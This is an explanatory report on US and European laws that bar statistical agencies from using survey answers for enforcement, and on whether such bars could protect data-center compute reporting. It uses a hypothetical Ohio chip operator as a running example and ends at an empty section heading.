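# Legal Bars on Using Statistical Data for Enforcement, and Whether They Could Protect Compute Reporting

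## Statistics, enforcement and the barrier between them

Governments collect some information only to produce statistics. A census office or an energy statistics agency surveys firms and households and publishes the totals. It also promises that no official will use an individual answer to tax, fine, license or prosecute whoever gave it. In the United States, that promise rests mainly on Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the Census Bureau, and the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which extends statistical confidentiality across federal agencies. Congress passed CIPSEA in 2002 and re-enacted it in revised form in 2018. A legal bar of this kind is a statistical firewall. Whether one could protect reports about compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, depends on how the promise works and how well governments have kept it.

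### One company, two forms

A hypothetical company, Dry Fork Computing, runs a 60-megawatt data center in Ohio. In the same week it receives two federal forms, one from a statistical agency and one from a regulator that enforces rules on where advanced chips may go. Both forms have the same questions: how many AI chips are on the site, how many hours they ran last year, how much electricity they used, and who rented them. Dry Fork bought 32,000 chips but shipped 2,000 of them abroad without a license, so its manager honestly reports 30,000 on each form.

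At the regulator, an official compares the form with the chip maker's sales records, notices the discrepancy and starts asking questions. The regulator collects the answers on the form for use in enforcement, and they can support a demand for documents, then a fine, and eventually a prosecution.

An analyst at the statistical agency may notice the same gap. The analyst can call Dry Fork to check that 30,000 is not a typing error, and can add the figure to the total for Ohio. But if the agency collected the form under a CIPSEA promise, the analyst may not give the regulator the form or the company's name unless Dry Fork consents and the head of the agency approves. This applies even though the gap gives the analyst good reason to suspect smuggling.

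The bar covers only the answer that Dry Fork gave the statistical agency, so the regulator can still ask the same question on its own form. The bar also does not fully protect false answers. Under the U.S. Code (2022), a statistical agency may give a response to law enforcement so that prosecutors can punish the giving of false statistical information. The honest "30,000" is therefore safe in the agency's files even though it points to an illegal shipment, while a false "32,000", written to hide the shipment, might not be. This difference fits the agency's aim of getting true answers.

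Dry Fork is fictional, but its position is plausible. In November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency within the Department of Energy, proposed a yearly survey of data centers whose results would be published only in aggregate under CIPSEA, as Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported. Days later Congress passed a bill that would also bring computing sites into Form EIA-861, an older annual report on the power industry, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). EIA's current instructions for Form 861 warn that the answers may be used for "administrative, regulatory, law enforcement, or adjudicatory purposes". If those terms stay the same, EIA could hold facts about one data center both in a protected statistical file and in a file open to enforcement use.

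### The terms

Dry Fork is the respondent on both forms, meaning the person or organization that supplies the data. The statutory definition also covers whoever the information is about, so Dry Fork would still count as a respondent if its power company filled in the form. Records of single respondents, such as Dry Fork's, are called microdata. A table combines many such records into figures like "Ohio, 38 sites, 410,000 chips".

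Data are in identifiable form when a reader could reasonably infer whose they are, directly or indirectly, so deleting the name is not enough. If a county has only one 60-megawatt site, a nameless record of that site still identifies Dry Fork. Published totals can also reveal a company's data. Suppose a county has two operators and the published total is 240 megawatts. Dry Fork can subtract its own 60 and learn that its rival has 180. Statistical agencies guard against this by withholding or blurring some cells, but not in every survey. EIA applies no such procedures to the totals from Form 861, and cautions that some of them rest on fewer than three respondents or mostly on one or two large ones. Compute data are hard to protect because a handful of companies own so much of the compute.

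A statistical purpose is the description, estimation or analysis of groups without identifying the people or organizations in them. The definition also covers supporting work, such as developing methods and maintaining the systems that produce the figures, so the analyst's telephone call to Dry Fork is legitimate. A nonstatistical purpose is any use of identifiable data that affects a particular respondent. This includes regulation, taxation and prosecution, but the statute also covers effects on "rights, privileges, or benefits", so an official could not use Dry Fork's answer to award it a subsidy either. Catching a smuggler and helping a struggling firm are both nonstatistical purposes, because the classification does not depend on how worthy the purpose is.

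The pledge of confidentiality is the statement respondents receive, when their data are collected, about who will see the data and for what use. EIA's *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019) lists 11 surveys that carried such a pledge during 2018, on subjects from diesel prices to uranium marketing. Respondents read that their information "will be used for statistical purposes only and is confidential by law", and that any EIA employee or agent who willfully disclosed identifiable answers risked jail, a fine or both.

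Not all of a statistical agency's forms come with this promise, and Form 861 is one that doesn't. The barrier depends far more on the terms of the particular collection than on which agency runs it. For that reason, the U.S. Code requires a statistical agency to clearly distinguish the data it collects for nonstatistical uses, and to notify the public of the possible use before collecting the data. To find out whether the barrier covers its data, a company has to read the form's disclosure paragraph, which is usually near the end.

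### Secret from whom?

"Confidential" can mean that the public may not see a company's answers, that its competitors may not, or that the government may not use them against the company. These protections overlap in practice, and official descriptions often run them together. NSF's *US Energy Information Administration*, EIA's entry on a federal portal for researchers, is typical. It states that EIA protects at least some data in about nine of every ten surveys, under CIPSEA or under an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. A company worried about prosecution would need to know which applies, because an exemption from that act does not stop the government from using the data against the company.

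Form EIA-8A, a yearly survey of coal traders' stocks and exports, shows why. In the form, EIA (2017) promised to withhold answers from the public as far as the Freedom of Information Act and the Trade Secrets Act allow. But the next paragraph explained that EIA must give company-specific data to other federal agencies that request it for official use, that a court may order its release, and that the data may be used for law enforcement.

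Secrecy from competitors works differently, because commercial information goes stale. For example, EIA withholds certain Form 861 figures about power marketers, firms that buy and sell electricity, until nine months after the end of the reporting year. It may then publish them under the company's name. By then the figures are presumably of little use to rivals, but the delay would not reassure a firm under investigation.

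A bar on the government's own use of the data is much harder to get, and energy law shows how easily information can be called "confidential" without one. *15 USC 796* makes certain energy information confidential, but not from committees of Congress, nor from the Attorney General, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several other bodies when they need it for their duties. Another part of the U.S. Code requires EIA to give information to any other Energy Department office that requests it and finds it relevant to its functions. In 1978 EIA sent 27 companies a new reporting form, along with its criteria for releasing their individual answers. According to *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, the Justice Department or the FTC could obtain a named company's data by stating in a written request, among other things, that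 it needed them for its lawful work. CIPSEA now specifically closes these energy-law routes, but only for data that EIA has collected under a pledge of confidentiality and set aside for exclusively statistical use.

A bar on government use of data works only if the data is also kept from the public, because an investigator can read a published record like anyone else. CIPSEA therefore counts a release under the Freedom of Information Act as a nonstatistical use of data collected under a pledge of confidentiality. Secrecy from the public can exist without such a bar, since officials can share a record among themselves while withholding it from everyone else.

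The limited evidence from most of the nineteenth century suggests that American companies feared the press or private publishers would expose their census returns. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) describes how in 1880 the head of the census, Francis Amasa Walker, publicly denied a rumor that his office was linked to the Bradstreet Commercial Agency, a private firm. The federal government regulated little at the time and had few reasons to want a factory's return. Companies began to worry about the government too when Congress started to regulate railroad rates and authorize investigations of monopolies. The paper traces the modern idea of statistical confidentiality to this period and to business returns. Officials extended it to answers about persons only later, starting with the census of 1910. A promise of confidentiality to companies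 that own AI chips would therefore protect business data, as the idea originally did.

Existing law already gives companies a fair amount of secrecy from the public and from rivals, but it is uncertain whether compute reports would also be protected from government use. A firm that has something to hide, or is just legally cautious, will want to know who inside the government can read its form.

### What there is to count, and who wants it

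Compute can be measured in several ways. The simplest is to count the specialized processors, or chips, that a company owns or houses, whether or not they are in use. Chip-hours measure use. One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour, so if Dry Fork's 30,000 chips run 70% of the time, they deliver about 184 million chip-hours in a year. Megawatts measure the electrical power that a site can draw. They are a cruder guide to computing, since newer chips do more with the same power, but utilities already meter electricity. Planners mostly want totals. US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, some 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). EIA holds that no source comprehensively measures what data centers consume, so utilities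 planning new connections, officials setting tariffs and investors all work from estimates, as Voltgrid News notes. When EIA (2026) began pilot surveys in March 2026, it asked about electricity consumption, energy sources, cooling and servers. Someone forecasting demand in northern Virginia needs only the sum of the answers and can use it without knowing which company gave which answer.

Enforcers need records that identify individual companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls, has to find out whether particular chips are where the buyer said they would be. A total of 410,000 chips for Ohio would not help it find the 2,000 that Dry Fork shipped abroad. A competition investigator wants each firm's share of the market and the terms on which it rents capacity to others. If AI safety rules impose duties on any developer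 that uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model, the regulator must know whether a particular company exceeded that amount in a particular training run. Records of chip-hours by site and customer would be a good place to start. It is well established that competition enforcers want such records, as the 1978 criteria suggest. That export control and AI safety regulators would want them too is a fairly safe inference from what the rules require.

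Statistical and enforcement aims can also be mixed before a survey exists. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked EIA in March 2026 for a mandatory survey of data centers, and the agency replied that it planned to develop one. Announcing the reply, Warren's office (2026) called the information "necessary to hold data center companies accountable", and said one aim was to make sure large technology companies keep their commitments to pay a fair share of utility costs. Totals might show whether data centers as a group are driving up other people's bills, but not whether a particular company has kept its commitments. If EIA collects the answers under a statistical pledge, nobody may use an individual company's answers to check that either.

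A government that both collects statistics and enforces the law can promise by statute to keep the two apart, but a later statute can override that promise. Congress did this in 1942, when it set aside the confidentiality of census records for the conduct of the war. A company deciding how to answer therefore has to consider how the law might change as well as the present law. If the promise holds, the evidence about Dry Fork's missing chips stays in a file that BIS may not open. Whether the promise is worth that loss depends on how much more truthfully companies answer when they believe it, and on how easily the enforcers could learn the same facts some other way.

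## Functional separation of statistics from administration

### A one-way flow

Statistical offices take much of their data from records that other officials made for other purposes. Tax files show which firms exist and roughly how big they are, and license files show who bought what. Under the principle of functional separation, statistical offices may use these administrative records to produce statistics, but officials may not use statistical records to decide individual cases.

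Suppose a statistical agency borrows a state licensing office's list of data centers, and Dry Fork's survey answer shows that the list has the wrong owner for one building. The agency can correct its own copy, but it can't tell the licensing office, which keeps using the incorrect list. The licensing office also keeps every right it had over its own records.

The term "functional separation" comes from the Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), a report to President Carter on how American institutions handled personal records. The Commission would have let statisticians receive identifiable records only if they showed a need and accepted strict safeguards. It also offered a test for borderline work, such as evaluating a government program. The work counts as research if knowing who the individuals are would not help it. Otherwise, nobody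 should promise the respondents confidentiality. A survey to find out whether particular companies were paying their share of utility costs would fail this test.

### Fairness and accuracy

The Commission gave two reasons for the principle. The first is fairness to respondents, who answer for society's benefit, get little or nothing in return, and shouldn't have their answers used as evidence against them. The second is the accuracy of the data, because respondents who expect trouble may refuse to answer, guess or lie, which makes the totals wrong.

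The two reasons, fairness to respondents and the accuracy of their answers, usually support the same conclusion, but not always. Handing a company's form to a prosecutor is just as unfair if nobody ever hears of it, but it won't make next year's answers worse. The false 1880 rumor linking Walker's census office to a credit agency wronged no one, but it could still have made manufacturers' returns less accurate.

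The fairness and accuracy arguments also differ when companies are given notice. Form EIA-861 warns companies that their answers may go to law enforcement, so a company can hardly complain of a broken promise when that happens, but it still has a motive to distort its figures. If an official uses Dry Fork's answer to award it a subsidy, fairness gives little ground for objecting, but accuracy does, because every firm would then have a reason to report more chips than it has.

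For the first half-century of American censuses, officials thought that an accurate count required making the returns public. The law required the assistant marshals who took the census to post the returns in two of the most important places in each district, so that anyone they had missed or recorded wrongly could come forward. Most of the facts were common knowledge locally, and few people seem to have minded. Robert C. Davis, in a history of the early censuses, calls giving up secrecy for accuracy "a dubious proposition in the long run".

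The principle sometimes also protects a respondent at the expense of someone with a better claim. In the 1970s an office in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare asked the National Center for Health Statistics, part of the same department, for identifiable data on family planning procedures so that it could check whether the consent procedures for sterilizations were adequate. The center refused, and the Secretary, who could have overruled it, did not. The Privacy Protection Study Commission thought he might well have done so if the history of the center's statute had been less clear. The refusal may have harmed patients more than it protected them.

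For companies, accuracy is a stronger reason for the separation than fairness. Fairness to a person rests on privacy and dignity, and a firm that has illegally shipped chips abroad has little claim to sympathy. The accuracy argument is especially strong for such a firm, because without the separation it would be the least likely to answer honestly. The American history of the separation also begins with concern for accuracy.

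### Business returns come first

Response to the 1820 census of manufactures was so poor that Congress left manufacturing out of the 1830 census. When the questions returned in 1840, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, assistant marshals had instructions to assure manufacturers that no names would appear in the tables and to treat what they learned about "the business of the people" as strictly confidential. They still posted the population returns from the same census in public.

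These early promises kept out neighbors and rivals, but they did not clearly bar other parts of the government. In 1850 the Secretary of the Interior, Thomas McKennan, told the marshals to treat the facts "as if obtained exclusively for the use of the Government", which did not rule out use by other federal offices. Walker's denial in 1880, when few federal investigators were yet asking to see the returns, was also mainly about outsiders. He called the returns confidential by nature and declared that no commercial agency or person had seen, or would see, "a single figure in the returns of any manufacturer".

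In 1903, Congress moved the Census Bureau into the new Department of Commerce and Labor. The department also housed the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies during Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against the trusts. The Secretary ordered the census director to open the manufacturers' schedules to the Bureau of Corporations. The director refused, citing the pledge of secrecy under which the census had obtained them. The dispute reached the cabinet, which decided that the government should not use the schedules this way.

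Anderson and Seltzer quote this account from the statistician Walter Willcox, who wrote it in 1914 and warned that his memory or information might be at fault. If he was right, the pledge survived because one official disobeyed his superior and the cabinet then backed the official, and a manufacturer could not have counted on either.

The U.S. Congress' *1909 Census Act* (1909) gave the pledge a stronger legal basis, at least for business. Section 24 required the officers of factories, mines, quarries and other productive establishments to answer the census or face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Section 25 limited the information furnished under section 24 to statistical purposes and allowed only sworn census employees to examine the individual reports. Section 30 let the Secretary call on any other department for information the census needed, so for companies the Act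 established both parts of the one-way flow, in which the census could receive information from other departments but not share individual reports with them.

Section 25 did not protect householders and farmers, because they answered under section 23. Section 32 let the director give copies of population and farm returns to governors and courts, and supply data to private individuals for genealogical or "other proper purposes". The act punished census employees for passing on information only if they did so without the director's authority. Factory owners had better protection, but they risked a fine of up to $10,000 for refusing to answer, compared with a maximum of $100 for householders.

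### A proclamation without a statute

On March 15, 1910, President William Howard Taft issued the first presidential proclamation on a census. He told the public that the census had nothing to do with taxation, army or jury service, compulsory schooling, immigration regulation or the enforcement of any law. He added that nobody could "be harmed in any way" by supplying the information, and that the law forbade every census employee, under heavy penalty, to disclose what they learned. This last claim overstated the law for population answers, because the director could authorize their disclosure.

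The gap mattered in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War and required young men to register for the draft. The 1910 census had recorded their ages, so a man whose family had told the enumerator that he was 16 could not easily claim to be under 21 seven years later. The Census Bureau supplied transcripts to the Justice Department and local draft boards, often after the police had arrested someone for evasion. It also gave some to men who were unsure of their own age, and both sides used them in court. According to Anderson and Seltzer, officials in Woodrow Wilson's administration argued that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law, and used the census answers to investigate and prosecute men who had failed to register.

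A government legal opinion of June 26, 1917, approved the practice, holding that the director could give names and ages to the draft authorities at his discretion because "it did not appear that any person would be harmed". The opinion's reading of harm is strange, since some of the men faced prosecution. Presumably its author thought that making a man do his legal duty did not count as harm. A promise of "no harm" offers little protection when the officials who want the data, or their lawyers, decide what harm means. A rule that limits data to statistical purposes leaves much less room for such interpretation, because drafting a particular man is plainly not a statistical purpose.

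Other items on Taft's list were no better protected. In 1920 the Justice Department asked census officials in Toledo for information about individuals' citizenship, for use in deportation cases. A second legal opinion again left the decision to the director, who could also consider whether the request would slow down the census. In 1922 the director, William Mott Steuart, admitted to Willcox that his bureau was "regularly furnishing" children's ages to the tax authorities, who were enforcing a tax on businesses that employed child labor. Steuart disliked the practice. It is an awkward precedent for companies because the information used to enforce the tax against them came from families' answers to the population census, so the bar on using companies' own returns did not prevent it.

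Taft's promise failed where no statute backed it. The 1920 opinion followed the census law, which barred the director from disclosing information from private businesses but did not restrict disclosure of population and farm answers. The comparison is an imperfect test of the statute's strength, because draft boards and deportation officers had little use for factory returns. But the government's lawyers looked to the statute to decide what they could release, and nobody seems to have thought that the proclamation bound them.

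A stubborn official could still help protect statistical records. Ethelbert Stewart ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics from 1920 to 1932, and a congressional committee reportedly threatened to subpoena his records on individual car makers. He is said to have replied, "You do, and I'll burn them first." The story comes from a colleague and reached print decades later, so the wording may be embellished.

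### The extension to individuals

Congress closed most of the gap in 1929. *An Act To provide for the fifteenth and subsequent decennial censuses* (1929) kept the old section 25 almost word for word, but applied it to all information furnished under the act and added "or individual" to the ban on publishing identifiable data. This gave householders the protection that manufacturers had had for twenty years.

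The new act banned disclosure, but a provision seven sections away still allowed some. The director could supply population and farm returns to governors and courts, and data from the population schedules to individuals, provided that nobody used the information "to the detriment of" the person concerned. *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (Anderson, 2022) argues that officials and the public accepted this seeming contradiction for most of the country's history. Congress did not remove most of the language authorizing such releases until 1976.

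The first recorded test of the 1929 wording came in 1930, when the Women's Bureau, a Labor Department office concerned with women's employment, asked for the names, addresses, occupations and employment status of women living in Rochester, New York. The Census Bureau passed the request to Attorney General William D. Mitchell, who decided on September 29 that the new law did not allow the release. The Women's Bureau may well have wanted the list for research, but Congress had restricted the individual reports to sworn census employees. The Census Bureau could now refuse a request without judging whether it was benign, and it went on to turn down law enforcement and security agencies routinely.

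### The principle in later texts

The Privacy Protection Study Commission restated the principle in 1977 and urged Congress to bind both the people who hold statistical records and the people who want them. Under its proposals, no official could use such a record to make a decision about an individual without that person's authorization, except within the research plan, and the record's keepers could not disclose it for other purposes. Someone whose record was improperly disclosed could sue the office that released it, the office that requested it, and anyone who had applied for a court order to get it, which would have given investigators their own reason not to request records.

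The Commission allowed exceptions to prevent continuing or imminent physical injury, to carry out audits that a federal statute expressly authorized, and to transfer old records to the National Archives. A court could also order disclosure in an investigation of the researchers or the agency, as long as nobody used the material as evidence against anyone else. All of this was advice to Congress, and it covered only citizens and permanent residents. A Federal Register notice (1996) extended functional separation to businesses and organizations, to assure respondents that the government would not use their answers against them in any action.

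Germany's version has more force. The Deutschlandmuseum's *Germans acquire the right to informational self-determination* recounts that the West German government planned a census for the spring of 1983 that asked about housing and work as well as people, and that citizens' groups called for a boycott. The census law let municipalities compare the answers with their registers of residents and correct the registers. It also barred officials from using what they learned to take measures against the person who had answered, which was in effect Taft's promise backed by a statute.

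The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld most of the census questions but struck down the register provision. The registration offices had to share their data with other authorities, so respondents could not foresee who would use their answers or why. The Court held that the no-detriment clause "falls short" because it could not make up for the damage that mixing statistical and administrative purposes did to respondents' protection and to the statistics. The Court also struck down clauses that let ministries and municipalities receive individual records without names, partly because recipients could easily identify people from the remaining details.

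Both reasons for functional separation appear in the judgment. The Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity, and it added that people who did not trust the census might not answer truthfully. Unlike any American promise to protect statistical data, the ruling binds the legislature as well as statisticians and administrators, because parliament cannot restore by ordinary statute what the Court has found unconstitutional.

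The Court still allowed some sharing. Statistical offices may share records that identify people if a statute expressly allows it, the recipient uses them only for statistics, and the recipient protects them equally well. The Court also let stand a clause on sharing data without names or addresses for scientific purposes. The state may collect data for administrative purposes alongside statistics, but the law must then specify those purposes, require that people be told about them, and protect people against incriminating themselves. It is less certain whether a company could rely on the judgment. The sharing clauses that the Court voided also covered answers to the census's survey of workplaces, but the right behind the ruling rests on human dignity, which is a weak basis for a company's claim.

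The judgment also gives reason to doubt that the flow of administrative data into statistics is harmless. The government could in theory have compiled its statistics from existing registers instead of questioning everybody. The Court did not accept that this would be less intrusive, because officials would first have to link each person's records, and it warned elsewhere in the judgment that such links could produce personality profiles. Functional separation limits what officials can do with a combined file, but the file still exists, and a later government may want to use it for other purposes.

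International rules are mostly less demanding. Principle 6 of the UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, requires individual data collected for statistics to be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". It covers companies as well as people. Principle 5 allows data to flow the other way, by letting statistical agencies draw on administrative records. Principle 6 lists no exceptions, not even for consent. Such strictness is easy to adopt because the principles do not legally bind statisticians or enforcers, though a country that breaks them risks its reputation.

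The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds both statisticians and most administrators, although a separate directive governs police and prosecutors. Its operative articles mainly address the flow of data into statistics. Under Article 5, an office that collected personal data for another purpose may reuse them for statistics, subject to the safeguards in Article 89. The bar on the reverse flow is in recital 162, part of the preamble, under which a statistical purpose excludes using the data to support decisions about a particular person. A recital guides interpretation but creates no prohibition of its own. The regulation also lets EU or national law authorize further uses for aims such as taxation or prosecution, if they are necessary and proportionate. It protects only natural persons, so a company like Dry Fork would have no protection under it for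 its own data.

For companies the more useful European text is Regulation 223/2009, which governs EU statistics and treats businesses as respondents just as it does people. Article 20 restricts confidential data obtained exclusively for European statistics to statistical purposes, unless the respondent has unambiguously consented to another use. Other provisions let statistical authorities exchange confidential data among themselves and give researchers access under conditions, and a 2015 amendment gave national statistical offices a right to use administrative records. The duty in Article 20 falls on the statistical authorities, so it affects a tax inspector or competition investigator indirectly, by barring the statisticians from handing over the data. Member states largely set the penalties for a breach. The EU's legislators can amend the regulation by the ordinary legislative procedure,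 much as Congress can amend CIPSEA.

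## What Title 13 and CIPSEA forbid, and whom they bind

An American company's protection depends on which agency sent the form. If the Census Bureau asked Dry Fork about its chips under Title 13, section 9 would automatically protect the answers. CIPSEA would protect answers given to EIA only if EIA had promised to keep them confidential and use them only for statistical purposes. The two laws restrict officials in much the same way, but they differ more over the copy of the form that Dry Fork keeps.

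### Section 9 of Title 13

Section 9 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code binds the Secretary of Commerce, every other officer and employee of the Commerce Department, and the local officials who act as census liaisons. None of them may use census information "for any purpose other than the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". The ban covers use as well as disclosure, so an official who used Dry Fork's answer against the company would break the law even without showing the form to anyone. Section 9 has no exception for emergencies or serious crimes.

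Its exceptions are narrow. Section 8 lets the Secretary give respondents copies of their own reports and do statistical work for paying customers. Nobody may use information supplied this way to a respondent's detriment, except to prosecute violations of Title 13. Governments get less protection than companies because section 9 does not cover facts that a census of governments takes from public records.

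Section 9 also forbids any publication that would let a reader identify the data of a particular person or establishment. To comply, the Census Bureau has withheld some cells of tables, swapped data and added statistical noise (small random changes to the published figures), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025). In the county where Dry Fork and one rival draw 240 megawatts between them, if the bureau published 231 or 252 instead, Dry Fork could only estimate its rival's 180.

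On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted the methods that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may use to disguise data, and the Census Bureau can no longer add noise. The department prefers coarsening, which means publishing broader categories or larger areas, and told reporters that this would "maintain public confidence in our data". John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the Census Bureau, warned in NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that coarsening would "reduce the level of detail drastically". The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) reported that in August the bureau indefinitely delayed data from the American Community Survey, its large household survey.

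The order leaves in place the ban on publishing data that identifies a respondent, so published data would be less detailed. A Census Bureau table of compute would probably have to combine Dry Fork's county with its neighbors or leave it out. The order does not apply to EIA, which belongs to a different department.

Only sworn officers and employees may examine individual reports, but the wording covers sworn staff of the whole Commerce Department, which includes BIS. Read literally, a sworn BIS officer could look at Dry Fork's return without breaching this clause. The officer could not lawfully act on it, because the limit to statistical purposes binds everyone in the department. That might not reassure a company much, since an investigator who has seen the figure of 30,000 can ask for Dry Fork's shipping records without mentioning what prompted the request.

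Finally, section 9 protects the file copy, the copy of a completed form that the respondent keeps. Congress added this clause in 1962, after a Supreme Court ruling left such copies open to investigators. No federal agency or official may require a company to hand over its copy, except the Secretary of Commerce for census purposes. The copy is "immune from legal process", and nobody may use it in a court case or an administrative proceeding without the company's consent. Unlike the other clauses, which bind the department that holds the data, this one binds the whole government, including the officials who want the data.

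The clause protects the form but not the facts on it, so BIS can still demand the invoices and shipping papers from which Dry Fork's manager worked out the figure. The statute's bar on evidence covers only the copies that respondents have kept, although the Congressional Research Service describes the bar as if it covered all census reports.

Under section 214, which the Census Bureau reproduces on its *Title 13* page, current or former staff who publish or communicate protected information face up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. The Congressional Research Service notes that the general federal law on fines may supersede the $5,000 limit. That law allows fines of up to $250,000 for a person convicted of a felony.

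### *Baldrige v. Shapiro*

The U.S. Supreme Court's main ruling on section 9 is *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), in which the justices unanimously rejected two local governments' requests for the Census Bureau's address lists. The 1980 census had found that Essex County, New Jersey, and the city of Denver had lost population. Both believed that the Bureau had listed occupied homes as vacant, and they wanted the lists so that they could check. Essex County sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and Denver sought the lists through discovery, the process by which the parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence.

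The requests were about as harmless as such requests get. The local governments wanted a more accurate count, which is arguably a statistical aim. The trial judge in Denver had told the bureau to remove all names and had required city employees to swear an oath of secrecy. Chief Justice Warren Burger held that the law still barred disclosure, because Congress had protected the raw data as well as the respondents' identities and had given the bureau no discretion to release them. He reasoned that the public would not care why the bureau had disclosed answers it had promised to keep confidential.

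The Court held that section 9, read with section 8, exempts raw census data from the Freedom of Information Act and creates a privilege in civil discovery. The bureau may therefore withhold the data even from a litigant who cannot win without them.

A company should not read too much into the decision. The holding concerns data "reported by or on behalf of individuals". Section 9 mentions establishments alongside individuals, so the reasoning should extend to a data center, but the Court did not have to decide that. It also did not address grand juries or congressional committees. Burger repeated an older rule that courts should read statutory privileges strictly, and noted that most courts did not automatically treat a Freedom of Information Act exemption as a privilege in litigation. Those remarks matter for CIPSEA, which did not exist when the Court ruled.

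### CIPSEA, clause by clause

Section 3572 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44* limits CIPSEA's protection to data that an agency acquires "under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which coordinates federal statistics, explained this requirement in the White House's *Implementation Guidance for Title V of the E-Government Act* (2006), a draft that it finalized the following year. If an agency promises both confidentiality and exclusively statistical use, CIPSEA applies even when the form does not name it. OMB also warned agencies that it would not approve a weaker promise worded too much like the CIPSEA pledge.

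An agency cannot make the CIPSEA pledge and keep the option of using the data for regulation. Under the draft guidance, an agency may not apply CIPSEA to information it collects for any nonstatistical purpose, except in cases such as interviewers who must report child abuse, and even then it must warn respondents beforehand. Section 3572 separately requires public notice of possible nonstatistical uses, like the warning on Form 861.

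Any federal agency, even a regulator, can make the CIPSEA pledge. BIS could in theory run a CIPSEA survey of chip owners, but it would then have to keep the answers away from its own enforcement work. It would also have to collect the answers itself unless another statute let it use contractors or other agents, because CIPSEA gives that power only to agencies that OMB recognizes as statistical.

An agency's officers, employees and agents may use data acquired under the pledge only for statistical purposes. The agency may disclose the data in identifiable form for another use only if the respondent consents, the agency head approves and no other law forbids it.

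Title 13 has no such general consent exception for the Census Bureau's own files. CIPSEA's exception could help or harm a company. Dry Fork might want EIA to confirm its figures to a bank, but BIS might also ask Dry Fork for consent when it applies for an export license or tries to settle a case. Section 3572 requires consent to be informed but doesn't mention pressure, so a company in that position would be relying on the head of EIA to refuse the disclosure.

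Data can also reach outsiders through agents. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines agents to include contractors' employees, university researchers and people working under another government body's authority. They may do only statistical work, and an officer or employee of the agency must supervise them. EIA could presumably designate a BIS analyst to help estimate the national stock of chips. The analyst would swear to observe the limits, see that Dry Fork reported 30,000 chips and later return to a job where that figure would be useful. Using it there would be illegal, but the violation would be very hard to prove.

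Statistical agencies may also want to compare their data. CIPSEA lets the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics share business data with each other for statistical purposes, but this arrangement does not include EIA.

An officer, employee or agent commits a felony by willfully disclosing protected data to a person or agency not entitled to them, knowing that the law prohibits it. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

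CIPSEA leaves intact any stronger protection that another statute gives the data. OMB's draft cites the Census Act as an example. The table compares the main provisions.

| | Title 13, sections 9 and 214 | CIPSEA, section 3572 |
|---|---|---|
| When protection starts | Automatically, for information supplied under Title 13 | When the agency acquires data under a pledge, for exclusively statistical purposes |
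| Who has to obey | Commerce Department staff and census liaisons; for file copies, the whole federal government | Officers, employees and agents of the agency that acquired the data |
| Permitted use | The statistical purposes for which the respondent supplied the information | Statistical purposes |
| Nonstatistical disclosure with consent | No general exception | Possible, if the agency head approves and no other law forbids it |
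| The company's file copy | Immune from legal process | No provision |
| What counts as a crime | Publishing or communicating protected information | Willful disclosure, knowing that the law prohibits it |
| Maximum penalty | Five years, $5,000 (possibly more under general fine law), or both | Five years, $250,000, or both |

### Where the clauses run out

The penalties do not clearly cover misuse inside an agency. Suppose EIA holds both a protected survey answer from Dry Fork and an unprotected Form 861 about the same site. An EIA official notices that the two disagree and uses the protected answer to pick Dry Fork for a compliance check. The official has broken section 3572, which limits use as well as disclosure, but the felony clause, as worded, does not apply because the official has not disclosed the answer to anyone. Section 214 of Title 13 has the same gap, since it punishes people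 who "publish" or "communicate" information.

OMB has not been consistent about this. Its 2006 draft correctly treated any inappropriate use as a violation of the law, but it also told agencies to train staff in the penalties for unauthorized "access, use and disclosures", as if all three were crimes under CIPSEA. OMB's 2024 rule tells agencies to warn staff about the penalty for willful disclosure, which is closer to the statute. The gap in criminal penalties is narrower than it first appears, because the felony clause applies if the official shares the answer with a colleague in an enforcement office who is not entitled to receive it. An official who keeps the answer private might still face discipline, or charges under some other law.

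CIPSEA is also less explicit about former employees. Section 214 covers anyone "being or having been" an employee, while CIPSEA's clause covers anyone "being" one. A court could well read CIPSEA to include an analyst who learned Dry Fork's answer on the job and leaked it after leaving, but Congress would have done better to copy the older wording.

The missing file-copy clause is probably more important to companies. Section 3572 regulates what agencies and their agents do with data, and OMB's model pledge promises confidentiality and exclusively statistical use, but neither mentions the copy in the respondent's own files. An investigator who cannot get the form from EIA could therefore ask Dry Fork for it. The investigator could ask for the company's invoices anyway, but a completed form is more useful because it has the total already worked out, in the company's own words, and shows which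 records are worth demanding.

A company also has little recourse if an agency breaks its promise. Neither section 9 nor section 3572 gives respondents a right to sue for damages. The Congressional Research Service notes that tax law does provide civil damages for unauthorized disclosure of tax information. A criminal case would depend on the Justice Department, which might be the office that wanted the data.

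### The 2024 rule

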